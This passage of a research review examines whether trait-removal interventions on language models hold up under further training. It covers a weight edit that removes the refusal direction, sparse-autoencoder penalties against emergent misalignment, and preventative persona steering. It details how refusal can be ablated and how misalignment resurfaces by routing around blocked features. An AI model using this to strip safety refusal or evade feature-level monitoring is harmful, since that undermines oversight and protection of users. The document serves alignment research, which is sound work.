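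This suggests that a model relearns a removed concept using nearby neurons when it can. But Lo and colleagues caution that the link is only a tendency and varies a lot between neurons. Their removal was also less targeted in some models than in others. In DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, removing the half of the neurons most associated with place names lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. So most of what that model needed for the task was already outside the neurons chosen for removal.

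### Refusal can return without its old direction

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on modern chat models. They changed one behaviour by editing the weights along a direction, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary data. Unlike a block, the edit could be reversed by training. This makes the result more informative in one way, because it shows whether gradient descent restores an old direction when it can.

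They used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To weaken refusal, they computed a unit direction $d$ from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then edited the matrices that write to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{edited}} = W_{\text{orig}} - a\, d d^\top W_{\text{orig}}$$

With $a = 1$, the outputs of these matrices have no component along $d$. The researchers used this full edit on three Llama models, and a partial edit that varied by layer on Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. To make answers shorter, they found a brevity direction and strengthened it by replacing the minus sign with a plus.

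Each edited model then went through two separate kinds of training, which updated all its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce example answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, for 1,024 steps. Glass and colleagues estimate that roughly 260 of the 262,144 examples, or about 0.1%, were refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own answers and a second model scored them, for about 420 steps.

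They measured how much of the edit's effect on behaviour survived with a preservation score. For refusal, where $R$ is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses, it is

$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{R_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{tuned}}}{R_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{edited}}}$$

A score of 1 means the effect fully survived, and 0 means the model refuses as often as it did originally. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of requests before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so its score is (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47.

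| Model | Original refusal rate | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | Preservation after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

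On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, while RLHF undid 2%. The complete reversal in SOLAR slightly overstates the recovery, because the same supervised fine-tuning also raised refusal in the unedited model from 0.60 to 0.79. The edited model therefore still refused less than it would have without the edit.

To see whether training had restored the old direction, they computed a recovery ratio for the weights:

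$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{tuned}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{orig}} \rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}} \rVert}$$

The vector $d^\top W$ determines how strongly each input makes the matrix $W$ write along $d$, and its length measures the matrix's overall ability to do so. A ratio of 0 means this ability is still at its edited level, and 1 means it is back to its original level. The mean ratio across all 20 runs was 0.004. For refusal after supervised fine-tuning, where most of the behaviour had returned, it was 0.010.

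Averaged over all the runs, training changed the weights along $d$ about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. This fits the gradient argument, since later layers may still respond to $d$, which would produce gradients that push earlier layers to write along it. But the changes were small, and in the fully edited models their mean cosine with the original pattern was only 0.07. By a separate measure, the weight update cancelled no more than 0.79% of the edit in any run.

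Glass and colleagues conclude that the models worked around the edit. The evidence is strongest for the Llama models, where the edit removed the direction completely and about half of the lost refusal still came back. Qwen3 and SOLAR recovered the most, but in both the edit left part of the direction in place. Their later layers could have learned to respond more strongly to what remained, which would restore refusal along the old direction without reversing the edit.

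Their experiment doesn't fully test for relocation, because they didn't remove $d$ again after fine-tuning to check whether refusal survived, and they didn't trace what carried it instead. The recovery ratio also covers only the output matrices of the attention and multi-layer perceptron parts, so it doesn't measure changes in the components that read $d$.

### Why RLHF kept the edit

Glass and colleagues think the results differed because supervised fine-tuning counteracted the edit more strongly than RLHF did. Supervised fine-tuning included written refusals, and training on each one directly raised the probability of refusing, even in a model that almost never refused. The RLHF runs used only the prompts. The scoring model gave harmful answers low scores, but those scores are a much sparser training signal. RLHF also has very few refusals to reward when the edited model refuses 1% of harmful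 requests.

The brevity results partly support this explanation. Few training examples in either dataset directly opposed short answers, and the average preservation score was 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.03 after RLHF. All three Llama models kept the full effect after supervised fine-tuning. But SOLAR went from 72 tokens per answer back to 128, about its original length, even though nothing in the data obviously favored longer answers.

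We can't attribute the whole difference to the type of training, because the RLHF runs also used different data, fewer than half as many steps and a learning rate ten times smaller. Glass and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a test of the two methods. A better test would vary the share of refusals in the supervised data and keep everything else fixed.

### Old behaviours and new traits

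Before the edit, these models had already learned to recognise harmful requests and to phrase a refusal, and the edit probably left much of both abilities intact. Fine-tuning may only have had to reconnect them, which would explain why a few hundred examples were enough. A model that learns a new trait under a block may have to build more of the route, so we should expect relocation to take longer.

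Nadaf produced emergent misalignment by adding a signal to a model that had never been trained on the bad data, so much of the machinery for acting on that signal must already exist before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may mostly teach the model to activate this machinery, in which case a block has to stop every way of activating it.

Glass and colleagues' result suggests that blocking a single direction may not be enough. If refusal came back by other routes even though training was free to restore the old direction, then blocking that direction throughout training probably wouldn't have stopped it. This inference depends on the untested assumption that $d$ no longer carried the behaviour.

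Nadaf's results suggest the opposite. Misalignment didn't return while the projection stayed in place during training. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the disposition, but in one case about 97% of the signal re-formed *inside* the subspace that the edit had cleared. Glass and colleagues studied a different behaviour and updated all the weights, whereas Nadaf used LoRA adapters, so it's hard to say which difference matters.

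Li and colleagues and Joad and colleagues removed a direction while a model was answering, which shows what the model can do without that direction before it adapts. The refusals that survived removal of the safety direction came through another route that required no further training, so a block on that direction would miss them from the first training step. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new misalignment latents after longer blocked training, which bears more directly on the separate question of whether a block that holds at first can later push a model onto other features.

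## What happened when misalignment features stayed blocked for longer?

BLOCK-EM, the penalty that Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied to sparse-autoencoder latents, nearly eliminated emergent misalignment after one epoch of training (one pass through the data). When they trained for longer with the penalty still on, much of the misalignment came back. Their follow-up tests make it likely that it returned through features outside the blocked set, but don't fully rule out a contribution from small changes in the blocked latents.

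### Choosing the latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The model learned to give such advice but also became misaligned on unrelated questions. They searched for the features responsible using a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the output of layer 20 (of 32). The autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of about 131,000 latents.

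Their search adapts an approach from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, 2026), which found "misaligned persona" features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. All three stages of the search use the same 44 prompts, designed to elicit misbehaviour such as deception.

1. *Activation shift.* They ran the original and the misaligned model on the prompts, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, and took the difference:

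$$\Delta_k = \bar{z}_k^{\text{misaligned}} - \bar{z}_k^{\text{original}}$$

They kept the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.

2. *Steering.* A latent can shift during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour, so they tested each candidate by adding its unit direction $\hat{d}_k$ to the layer-20 activation of every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s\, \hat{d}_k$$

Here $s$ is the median length of an activation, about 14.9, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They pushed the original model in the direction of the latent's shift and measured how much misalignment this induced. They then pushed the misaligned model the opposite way and measured how much misalignment this repaired. The pushes were large, at 0.7 and 0.4 times the length of a typical activation. Up to 80 latents with the highest combined scores advanced to the last stage.

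3. *Calibration.* A strong push can break a model, which may look like a repair. For each remaining latent, they tried a range of strengths and used the strongest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Among the latents that could both induce and repair misalignment at that strength, they chose the 20 that repaired the most.

The steering tests improved the selection of latents to penalise. Penalising 20 random latents during fine-tuning didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest shifts reduced it only partly.

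A feature that can steer a finished model isn't necessarily one that training uses, so a set of latents chosen by steering could miss some of the features that fine-tuning relies on. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5 models that expressed misalignment when they steered a model along it at answer time. Steering toward the same direction during training did not install the misalignment.

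### What the penalty covers

After choosing the latents, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the original model again, adding a one-sided squared penalty, $\lambda L_{\text{block}}$, to the task loss. This penalty discourages rises in the latents that had risen with misalignment and falls in those that had fallen. The block was much weaker when they randomly swapped latents between the two groups or penalised only one group.

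The penalty covers only the tokens of the training answers, so nothing directly limits the blocked latents on question tokens or on text outside the fine-tuning data. This affects how to interpret what happened later, because emergent misalignment appears on questions unlike those in the training data.

### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu evaluated misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two judge models rated the severity of misalignment in each answer from 1 to 5, and answers that scored 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The judges labelled refusals and incoherent answers separately, and counted off-topic and absurd answers as incoherent.

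| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no block) | 40% | Low |
| 1,000 | 21% | Negligible |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

The original model gave no misaligned answers, so the strongest penalty prevented nearly all of the effect, but it also substantially reduced coherence. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the model still gave bad financial advice about as often as it did without a penalty. The block was therefore selective, whereas Nadaf's projection removed the narrow behaviour along with the broad misalignment.

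Freezing layers 21 to 32 produced a better trade-off. The penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, with little change in incoherence. When these later layers are trained, only the task loss updates them, and they may partly undo the block.

Blocking the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other training data, including health, legal and career advice. Averaged over six domains, a penalty of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the narrow behaviour the data was meant to teach became about 4% less common. Blocking latents found with bad health advice also reduced misalignment from financial advice.

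Blocking the latents found with financial advice also reduced misalignment in models that learned to introduce vulnerabilities into code, so advice and code probably share at least part of a route to misalignment in Llama. Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the misalignment directions of models trained on bad advice and on insecure code. The two results can both be true, because the studies used different models and 20 latents cover much more than one direction.

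Misalignment also depended on how many latents were blocked. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. Penalising only the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect, so those three weren't especially important. This suggests that many features contribute to misalignment and that a model can partly compensate for the loss of a few. Blocking 20 may therefore have been enough for one epoch but not for longer training.

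### Misalignment returns

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs with the same penalty to see whether the block would last. They used a constant learning rate of $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$, which matched the average rate in the one-epoch runs, where the rate started at twice that value and fell steadily to zero.

Misalignment gradually returned as training continued, even under strong penalties. The most closely examined checkpoint, trained for two epochs with a penalty of $\lambda = 3{,}000$, gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, most of the way back to the 40% seen after one epoch without any penalty. One-epoch runs with penalties of 1,000 and 100,000 ended at 21% and 2.8%, so a one-epoch run at 3,000 would probably have ended between those rates. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the learning-rate schedules differed.

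The extra training wasn't very long. With 64 examples per step, one epoch of 5,900 examples takes about 92 steps, so misalignment had returned within 200 steps. This fits the theory that under a fixed block, training keeps pushing the model to encode the trait in other ways for as long as the trait helps with the task.

### Could later layers have worked around the block?

Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Because those layers stayed identical to the original model's, any change in behaviour must have come from changes in the output of layer 20, the blocked layer. The later layers must already have been able to turn those changes into misaligned answers, since they could not adapt during training.

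The frozen run shows that later layers didn't need to adapt, but the better one-epoch trade-off with those layers frozen suggests that they still help when they are trainable.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching to test the misaligned model from the checkpoint in which all layers had trained. Each time it generated a token, they ran the original model on the same text and copied the original's layer-20 activation for the newest token into the misaligned model. The later layers then ran with their fine-tuned weights. Misalignment fell from about 32% to zero, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals.

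So the fine-tuned later layers couldn't produce the misalignment on their own. They depended on a signal in the layer-20 activations of the generated tokens. The patch left the question's activations unchanged, so a signal stored only there wasn't enough either. This matters because the blocked latents could have risen on question tokens, which the penalty doesn't cover.

But the patch doesn't identify which features caused the misalignment, because it replaces the whole activation of 4,096 numbers, including whatever the blocked latents contribute. The result would look the same whether the cause was other features or small increases in the original 20 latents.

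In a second experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu patched only the question's tokens, one layer at a time, and then let the model answer normally. Patching layers before the block reduced misalignment more than patching layers after it. They describe this as weak evidence that earlier layers matter, which seems right. An early patch changes the input to almost every later computation on the question, so we might expect it to have a larger effect than a late patch regardless of where the misalignment arose.

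### Could the latents have changed meaning?

The autoencoder stayed fixed while the model changed, so a latent that once tracked misalignment might have come to track something else. Ustaomeroglu and Qu argue against this, noting that the autoencoder's reconstructions stayed accurate during the longer training. They also cite earlier findings that autoencoder features usually keep their function when a base model is instruction-tuned, which changes the model more than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

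This makes a wholesale change in the features unlikely, but it is weak evidence about the 20 that matter. Reconstruction error averages over the whole activation, so it would barely change if a few of the 131,000 latents took on new roles. It also doesn't measure how a latent affects behaviour. A better test would repeat the steering experiments with the original 20 latents in the re-emerged model. If steering against them no longer repaired misalignment, either their meaning had changed or the model no longer depended on them. Steering the same model further along them could help distinguish these possibilities, since latents that had kept their meaning should still be able to make misalignment worse.

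### Did other features at the same layer take over?

The remaining explanation is that earlier layers learned to use directions at layer 20 that the original 20 latents didn't cover. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for these directions by repeating their three-stage selection, this time comparing the model in which misalignment had re-emerged with the original model.

Twenty latents had some ability to steer misalignment. Each latent's score is the share of answers it makes misaligned in the original model plus the share it corrects in the misaligned model. Their average score was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set.

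The two averages aren't fully comparable. For the original latents, the repair part of the score came from the model trained without a penalty, while for the new ones it came from the re-emerged model. The re-emerged model had less misalignment to repair, which could explain part of the gap. The score for the original latents also doesn't show whether they still influenced the re-emerged model's behaviour, because it wasn't measured on that model.

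The search shows that layer 20 contains other directions that can affect misalignment, but not that the block caused the model to use them. Up to 80 latents had passed the first steering test in the original search, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked only 20. Some of the others may carry part of the trait in any model fine-tuned on this data. In that case, the block would have suppressed one part of the trait while the rest kept growing at its usual rate.

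For someone monitoring the blocked latents, this would still count as relocation, since something else would carry the trait. But a better search might find the remaining features if the first set was just incomplete, whereas if the block itself pushes the trait onto new features, blocking those may push it onto others. One could distinguish the two explanations by also training for two epochs without the penalty and measuring how far the new latents rise. A larger rise in the blocked model would suggest that the new latents were compensating for the blocked ones.

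### Was the penalty just too weak?

A penalty of finite strength doesn't have to enforce a constraint exactly, as Fel and colleagues note. With a squared penalty, a small violation is in fact expected whenever it helps with the task. Suppose raising a latent by $z$ lowers the task loss by $gz$. The total change in the loss is then $-gz + \lambda z^2$, which is lowest at

$$z = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

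This is above zero for any finite $\lambda$, so the blocked latents may have risen a little in the re-emerged model. The question is whether they rose enough to cause the misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tracked $L_{\text{block}}$ across the longer training and found that it stayed near zero. They take this as evidence that the blocked latents weren't responsible. The measure has a weakness, since squaring makes small rises look even smaller, but a rough calculation supports their reading. Suppose the rises lowered the task loss by as much as 1.0, which is a generous guess. If training found the best trade-off, the cost of the penalty can't exceed that saving, so with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, $L_{\text{block}}$ is at most 1/3,000. Spread evenly over 20 latents, this allows a typical rise of

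$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{3{,}000 \times 20}} \approx 0.004$$

In the original search, the latents chosen for extra testing had shifted by at least 0.042, about ten times as much as the blocked latents. The comparison is loose because the two sets of shifts come from different text. Still, it suggests that the blocked latents were well below the levels that normally accompany misalignment, at least on the training answers.

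The effect of penalty strength is harder to interpret. The formula implies that a penalty ten times stronger makes the rises about ten times smaller, so the return of misalignment under strong penalties counts against this explanation. But in the one-epoch runs, increasing $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 100,000 still cut misalignment from 21% to 2.8%, even though the rises should already have been small at 1,000. Small rises may cause more misalignment than their size suggests, or a very strong penalty may also restrain other features whose directions overlap with those of the blocked latents.

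The calculation also doesn't cover the evaluation questions. The blocked latents could stay low in financial answers but rise when someone asks the model about power or deception. Training doesn't reward this directly, since it includes no such questions, but it could happen as a side effect of other weight changes. Measuring the 20 latents on the evaluation prompts would be an easy way to check.

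A more decisive test would patch the re-emerged model's activations while it answers. The first patch would restore the 20 blocked latents to their original values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The second would keep the blocked latents as they are and restore everything else. If the misalignment persisted under the first patch and disappeared under the second, features outside the blocked set would be carrying it. For now, relocation within layer 20 or earlier is the most likely explanation, but the causal evidence shows only where the signal is, not which features carry it.

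### Blocking a larger set

Blocking more latents, including newly found ones, partly restored the block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer training with 100 latents blocked, drawn from both the original search and the search on the model whose misalignment had re-emerged. Misalignment was consistently lower across epochs and penalty strengths than with the original 20.

They interpret this as further evidence that other directions at the same layer had helped misalignment return. But the larger set has five times as many latents, so the improvement may have little to do with where the new ones came from. In one-epoch experiments with 15 sets, blocking larger sets generally led to less misalignment, and the source of the latents made little difference once they accounted for size. A fairer comparison would use 100 latents chosen entirely from the original search. If the set that includes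 latents from the re-emerged model still led to less misalignment, that would be much stronger evidence that the model had come to rely on those latents.

Penalising more latents can also interfere with training in general. In the same experiments, large enough sets tended to weaken the narrow behaviour, and a large set with a strong penalty could make training unstable. However, a set of 42 latents reduced misalignment by at least 95% across the six domains after one epoch, while the narrow behaviour became more common than without a block.

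Ustaomeroglu and Qu also suggest penalising several layers at once and adjusting the penalty's strength during training. Blocking a later layer instead of layer 20 seems less promising. When they selected and penalised latents at layer 32, the block was much weaker from the start, although that layer's autoencoder had been trained on a slightly different version of the model.

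## Where does the trait go under preventative steering?

Penalizing or projecting out a trait direction leaves a prediction error that training can reduce by representing the trait elsewhere. Preventative steering instead adds a persona vector that supplies the trait during training, so the model can fit malicious text without learning as much malice. This weakens the pressure to move the trait to other representations, but the model usually still learns some of it.

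In the best-studied case, the steered model had a lower reading along the malice vector than the original model, yet about 30% of its test answers were still malicious. The low reading probably comes from a roughly constant shift that the model learned in order to cancel the added vector. It's still unclear what causes the remaining malicious answers.

### Why adding a trait can prevent it

A model with a single adjustable number shows the idea. Let $b$ be how far training shifts the model's own reading, in multiples of the persona vector, and suppose a total shift of 1 fits the malicious data best. With $\varepsilon$ copies of the vector added during training, the loss and the resulting change in $b$ are

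$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + \varepsilon - 1)^2, \qquad \dot{b} = 1 - \varepsilon - b$$

Training stops changing $b$ when it reaches $1 - \varepsilon$.

| Added vector $\varepsilon$ | First change in $b$ | Shift left once the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Upward | +1: the model learns the trait |
| 1 | None | 0: the model stays as it was |
| 2 | Downward | −1: the reading falls below its original level |

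At $\varepsilon = 1$, the error is zero, so training does not push any weight to change, including those that could encode the trait along another direction. A strong penalty on $b$ or a projection would leave most or all of the error in place, so training would still push the model to encode the trait along another direction.

Some evidence suggests that real persona features can play this role. When Wang steered an unmodified model toward a "toxic persona" latent, its loss fell on every fine-tuning dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Fel and colleagues describe steering, inoculation prompting and data filtering as different ways to "explain away" an unwanted concept, so that training is less likely to teach it.

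### How steering changes the gradient

Grant and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on 4,681 malicious answers, adding the malice vector to every token's activation after layer 20 (of 28) with $\varepsilon = 2$. To see which way training was pushing the reading, they measured

$$C = \cos\!\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, v\right)$$

and averaged it over tokens. The negative gradient is the direction in which moving the activation would lower the loss fastest. A positive $C$ therefore means that a higher reading would help the model fit the data, and a negative $C$ means that a lower one would.

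Before training, the average cosine was 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it. These cosines are small because activations have thousands of dimensions, but the simple model predicts the change in sign for a large $\varepsilon$. Inoculation prompts lowered the average only to 0.0023, and with neutral prompts it was 0.0145.

A random vector of the same length also produced downward pressure along its own direction. But without the random vector, the gradient along that direction was near zero, so there was no upward pressure to reverse. After training with the random vector, the model kept 98% of the malice it would have learned without any defence, and with a sycophancy vector rescaled to the same length, it kept 95%. The protection therefore depends on which vector is added and isn't just a result of disturbing the activations.

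The sign change is closely linked to the loss. Since the same vector is added at every token $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{h_t} L,\, v \rangle$$

The loss falls as $\varepsilon$ increases until the total gradient along $v$ changes sign, and then it rises. On the malicious data, the loss was lowest at about $\varepsilon = 0.75$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the strength used in the main experiment, the vector made the data harder to predict, with an average loss of 3.968 compared with 3.703 without it. This doesn't fit the idea that steering works only by explaining the trait away. Explaining away fits inoculation prompts better, since they lowered the loss to 3.358.

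The simple model also predicts that the trait should disappear once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.75, but malice fell much more gradually. On the judge's scale of 0 to 100, it was 91.7 after training without a defence, 63.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 33.3 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 2.8 at $\varepsilon = 9$. One vector evidently can't substitute for everything the language model learns from malicious answers.

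Steering strongly enough for near-complete protection also makes the model learn less of the data's other features. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, a model trained without steering wrote 99% of its letters as capitals. With steering, this fell to 51% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 9% at $\varepsilon = 9$. Some of the protection at high strength may therefore come from the model learning less from the data in general.

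### What the gradient edits show

Grant and colleagues tested whether the gradient along the vector matters by forcing that gradient to lower the reading, forcing it to raise the reading, or deleting the gradient, in each case at every layer and token. These runs lasted one epoch, so their scores aren't comparable with scores from the three-epoch runs.

| Edit along the malice vector | Malice, no defence | Malice, steering | Malice, inoculation prompting |
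|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Forced downward | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced upward | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Deleted | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

Without a defence, the same edits along a random direction left malice between 90.2 and 91.8. Forcing the malice component upward during training on ordinary, harmless answers also made a model malicious (97.7). So pressure along the malice direction can cause or prevent the trait.

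Deleting the component, however, barely reduced malice. Forcing it downward does much more than reverse the usual pressure, which helps explain the contrast. Suppose the component is +3 at one token and −2 at another, where positive values push the reading up. The average is +0.5. Deleting the component changes the average to 0, but forcing it downward gives −3 and −2, for an average of −2.5. Forcing makes pressures that normally cancel add up at every training step.

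We therefore can't infer much about ordinary steering from the forced runs. Forcing the component upward in the undefended run on malicious data also cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0. When Grant and colleagues forced it downward for three epochs, the model's average reading fell from −22.8 to −859.8 and its answers became gibberish.

The deletion result is more informative about relocation. It shows that a model can learn malice almost as well when the loss puts no direct pressure on its activations to move along the malice vector. This could happen because the trait forms along other directions, or because the activations still move along the vector indirectly.

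The indirect route is the drift that changes to shared weights can cause. Write $J_t$ for the derivatives of the activation at token $t$ with respect to the weights. For a small step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the activation changes by

$$\Delta h_t \approx -\eta \sum_{t'} J_t J_{t'}^\top \nabla_{h_{t'}} L$$

The matrices $J_t J_{t'}^\top$ mix directions and tokens. Take an activation with two numbers, where the vector points along the first axis, and let the matrix be

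$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we delete the gradient along the first axis and leave a push of $(0, 1)$, the activation moves in the direction $(0.5, 1)$. It still moves along the axis we tried to block, half as fast as it moves along the other one.

Grant and colleagues tracked readings for the undefended, steered and forced-downward models, but not for the model trained with the component deleted. That reading would show whether the trait relocated. Without it, the result shows only that this kind of gradient edit doesn't prevent the trait. Nadaf's edit of the weight gradient also failed to prevent it.

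The steering column shows that the gradient along the vector explains only part of the protection. Steering lowered malice by 66 points in these shorter runs, and still by about 46 points when that component was deleted. A separate analysis found that at most about 8% of steering's change to the layer-20 gradient, measured by squared size, lies along the malice vector. Adding the vector changes the model's predictions, which also changes the gradient in many other directions.

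### A lower reading with some malice left

After the full three epochs, Grant and colleagues removed the vector and the prompts and measured each model's activations at layer 20.

| Model | Malice score | Reading along the malice vector, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0 |
| Undefended | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | −7.0 |

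The steered and inoculated models were about equally malicious, but their readings had moved in opposite directions. On the original scale, the steered model would appear *less* malicious than a model that never gave malicious answers.

In the first three rows, all without steering, the reading rose roughly in proportion to malice. A straight line from the original model to the undefended one predicts +2.0 for the inoculated model, close to the actual +2.2. The same line predicts +2.1 for the steered model, about 9 units above its actual reading. Three points are too few to establish a general rule, but steering clearly changed how the reading relates to malice.

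The malice scores and the readings also come from different text. The scores come from the models' answers to 20 open-ended questions, ten per question. The readings are averages over the malicious training examples, which the researchers fed to every model. This makes the models easy to compare, but it doesn't show the reading while the steered model writes its own malicious answer. The steered model's score of 33.3 also averages very different answers. About 30% scored at least 50, and many were harmless, so the reading could be high in some answers and low in others.

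### Has the trait moved, or has the scale shifted?

One explanation for the mismatch is a constant shift. Training lowered the model's own reading to compensate for the vector, and the reading stayed low after the vector was removed. The malice that the model learned could still lie along the same direction, with malicious answers giving higher readings than harmless ones, but around a lower average. The other explanation is that this malice moved to other representations. Both could be true, since a constant shift would explain only the low average.

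The evidence for a shift is fairly strong. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, so a model can easily learn a shift. LoRA adapters often seem to learn something similar. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what adapters added to activations on training examples and on an unrelated passage. For most tasks, nearly all the additions lay along a single line, although their size and sign could depend on the text.

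The size of the effect also seems to depend on how much of the vector is added, as the simple model predicts. The undefended model already had a malice score of 91.7. Grant and colleagues trained it again on the same data with steering at $\varepsilon = 2$, and its malice ended 61 points lower than after the same training without steering. At every strength they tested, the drop was within 2.8 points of the malice that steering had prevented in the original model. The final level of malice therefore depended on the strength of steering and hardly at all on whether the model was malicious to begin with. No set of inoculation prompts lowered the score by more than 1.6 points in this test.

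Changes in the gradient during training provide further evidence. In the steered run, the downward pressure with the vector present shrank from −0.0226 to −0.0040 and the reading settled at a stable level, as we'd expect if the model was learning to compensate. With the vector temporarily removed, the upward pressure grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308. Raising the reading would still have helped the model fit malicious text, so later layers had not stopped using the direction. If another route had fully replaced the vector, this upward pressure should have faded, as it did in the undefended model once it had learned the trait.

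Drake and Eberstadt tried the opposite intervention, subtracting a misalignment direction while fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. At the stronger of two settings, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size, while subtracting a random direction never raised misalignment above its usual level. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model overcompensated for the missing direction, which is the same mechanism in reverse.

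Nadaf uses this result to distinguish steering from projection. Subtracting a vector pushes the reading below its normal level, so training can compensate by raising it. Projection deletes the component whatever its size, so raising the reading beforehand has no effect. The two methods can therefore have opposite effects on the trait, even though both seem to remove the direction.

This explains the low average better than it explains the remaining malice. Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, offers a clue about the latter. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested the same models with Qwen's default system prompt, the steered model's malice fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's fell from 31.6 to 1.2, but the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the malice that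 survives steering therefore depends on cues from training. A constant shift can't produce this difference by itself, so some other signal must make the model more malicious under the training prompt. That signal could lie along the malice vector or somewhere else.

### How to separate the two explanations

A simple first check is to measure the steered model's readings on harmless text. If the shift is constant, those readings should also be about 7 units below the original model's. A drop only on malicious text would suggest that training changed how the model represents malice specifically.

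The next step is to compare the steered model's malicious answers with its harmless ones. If the remaining malice still lies along the vector, the malicious answers should have higher readings, and the undefended model should show this gap too. If the malice has moved elsewhere, the gap should be small, and a persona vector refitted on the steered model should separate the answers better than the original vector does. This comparison isn't decisive, because a gap may only reflect the model detecting malice in the text it processes.

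Intervening while the model answers would give a clearer result. One could hold the reading at its average across the steered model's harmless answers and check whether the malicious answers stop. If they continue, the malice has moved to other representations.

An ordinary projection, which sets the reading to zero, is a bad way to run this test. On the malicious training text, the reading averaged −22.9 in the original model and about −29.9 in the steered model. Zero is far above both averages, so projecting the direction out could push the steered model toward malice.

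### Why steering fails on hallucination

Preventative steering works much less well on hallucination, the tendency to make things up. With $\varepsilon = 9$, Grant and colleagues reduced the hallucination score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 99.3 to 86.0, while inoculation prompting reduced it to 60.7. The gradient along the hallucination vector had changed sign at about $\varepsilon = 1.14$, well below the value they used, so downward pressure along a persona vector doesn't guarantee protection against the trait.

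The failure was more complete on Qwen3-4B, where steering at $\varepsilon = 3$ reduced the score only from 99.2 to 98.5. The gradient already pushed the reading down before the vector was added. (This measure was slightly different, averaging the gradient over tokens before taking the cosine.) Fitting the hallucinated answers didn't require a higher reading, so adding the vector didn't help the model fit them. The model probably learned to hallucinate some other way, with or without steering. If so, the block didn't relocate the trait, which may never have depended on that direction.

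The gradient test doesn't reliably predict which vectors will fail. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting gradient was also slightly downward, but steering still cut the score from 94.2 to 37.1.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found the same weakness in three models. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table compares fine-tuning on hallucinated answers without steering and with steering at their maximum strength of 3.

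| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

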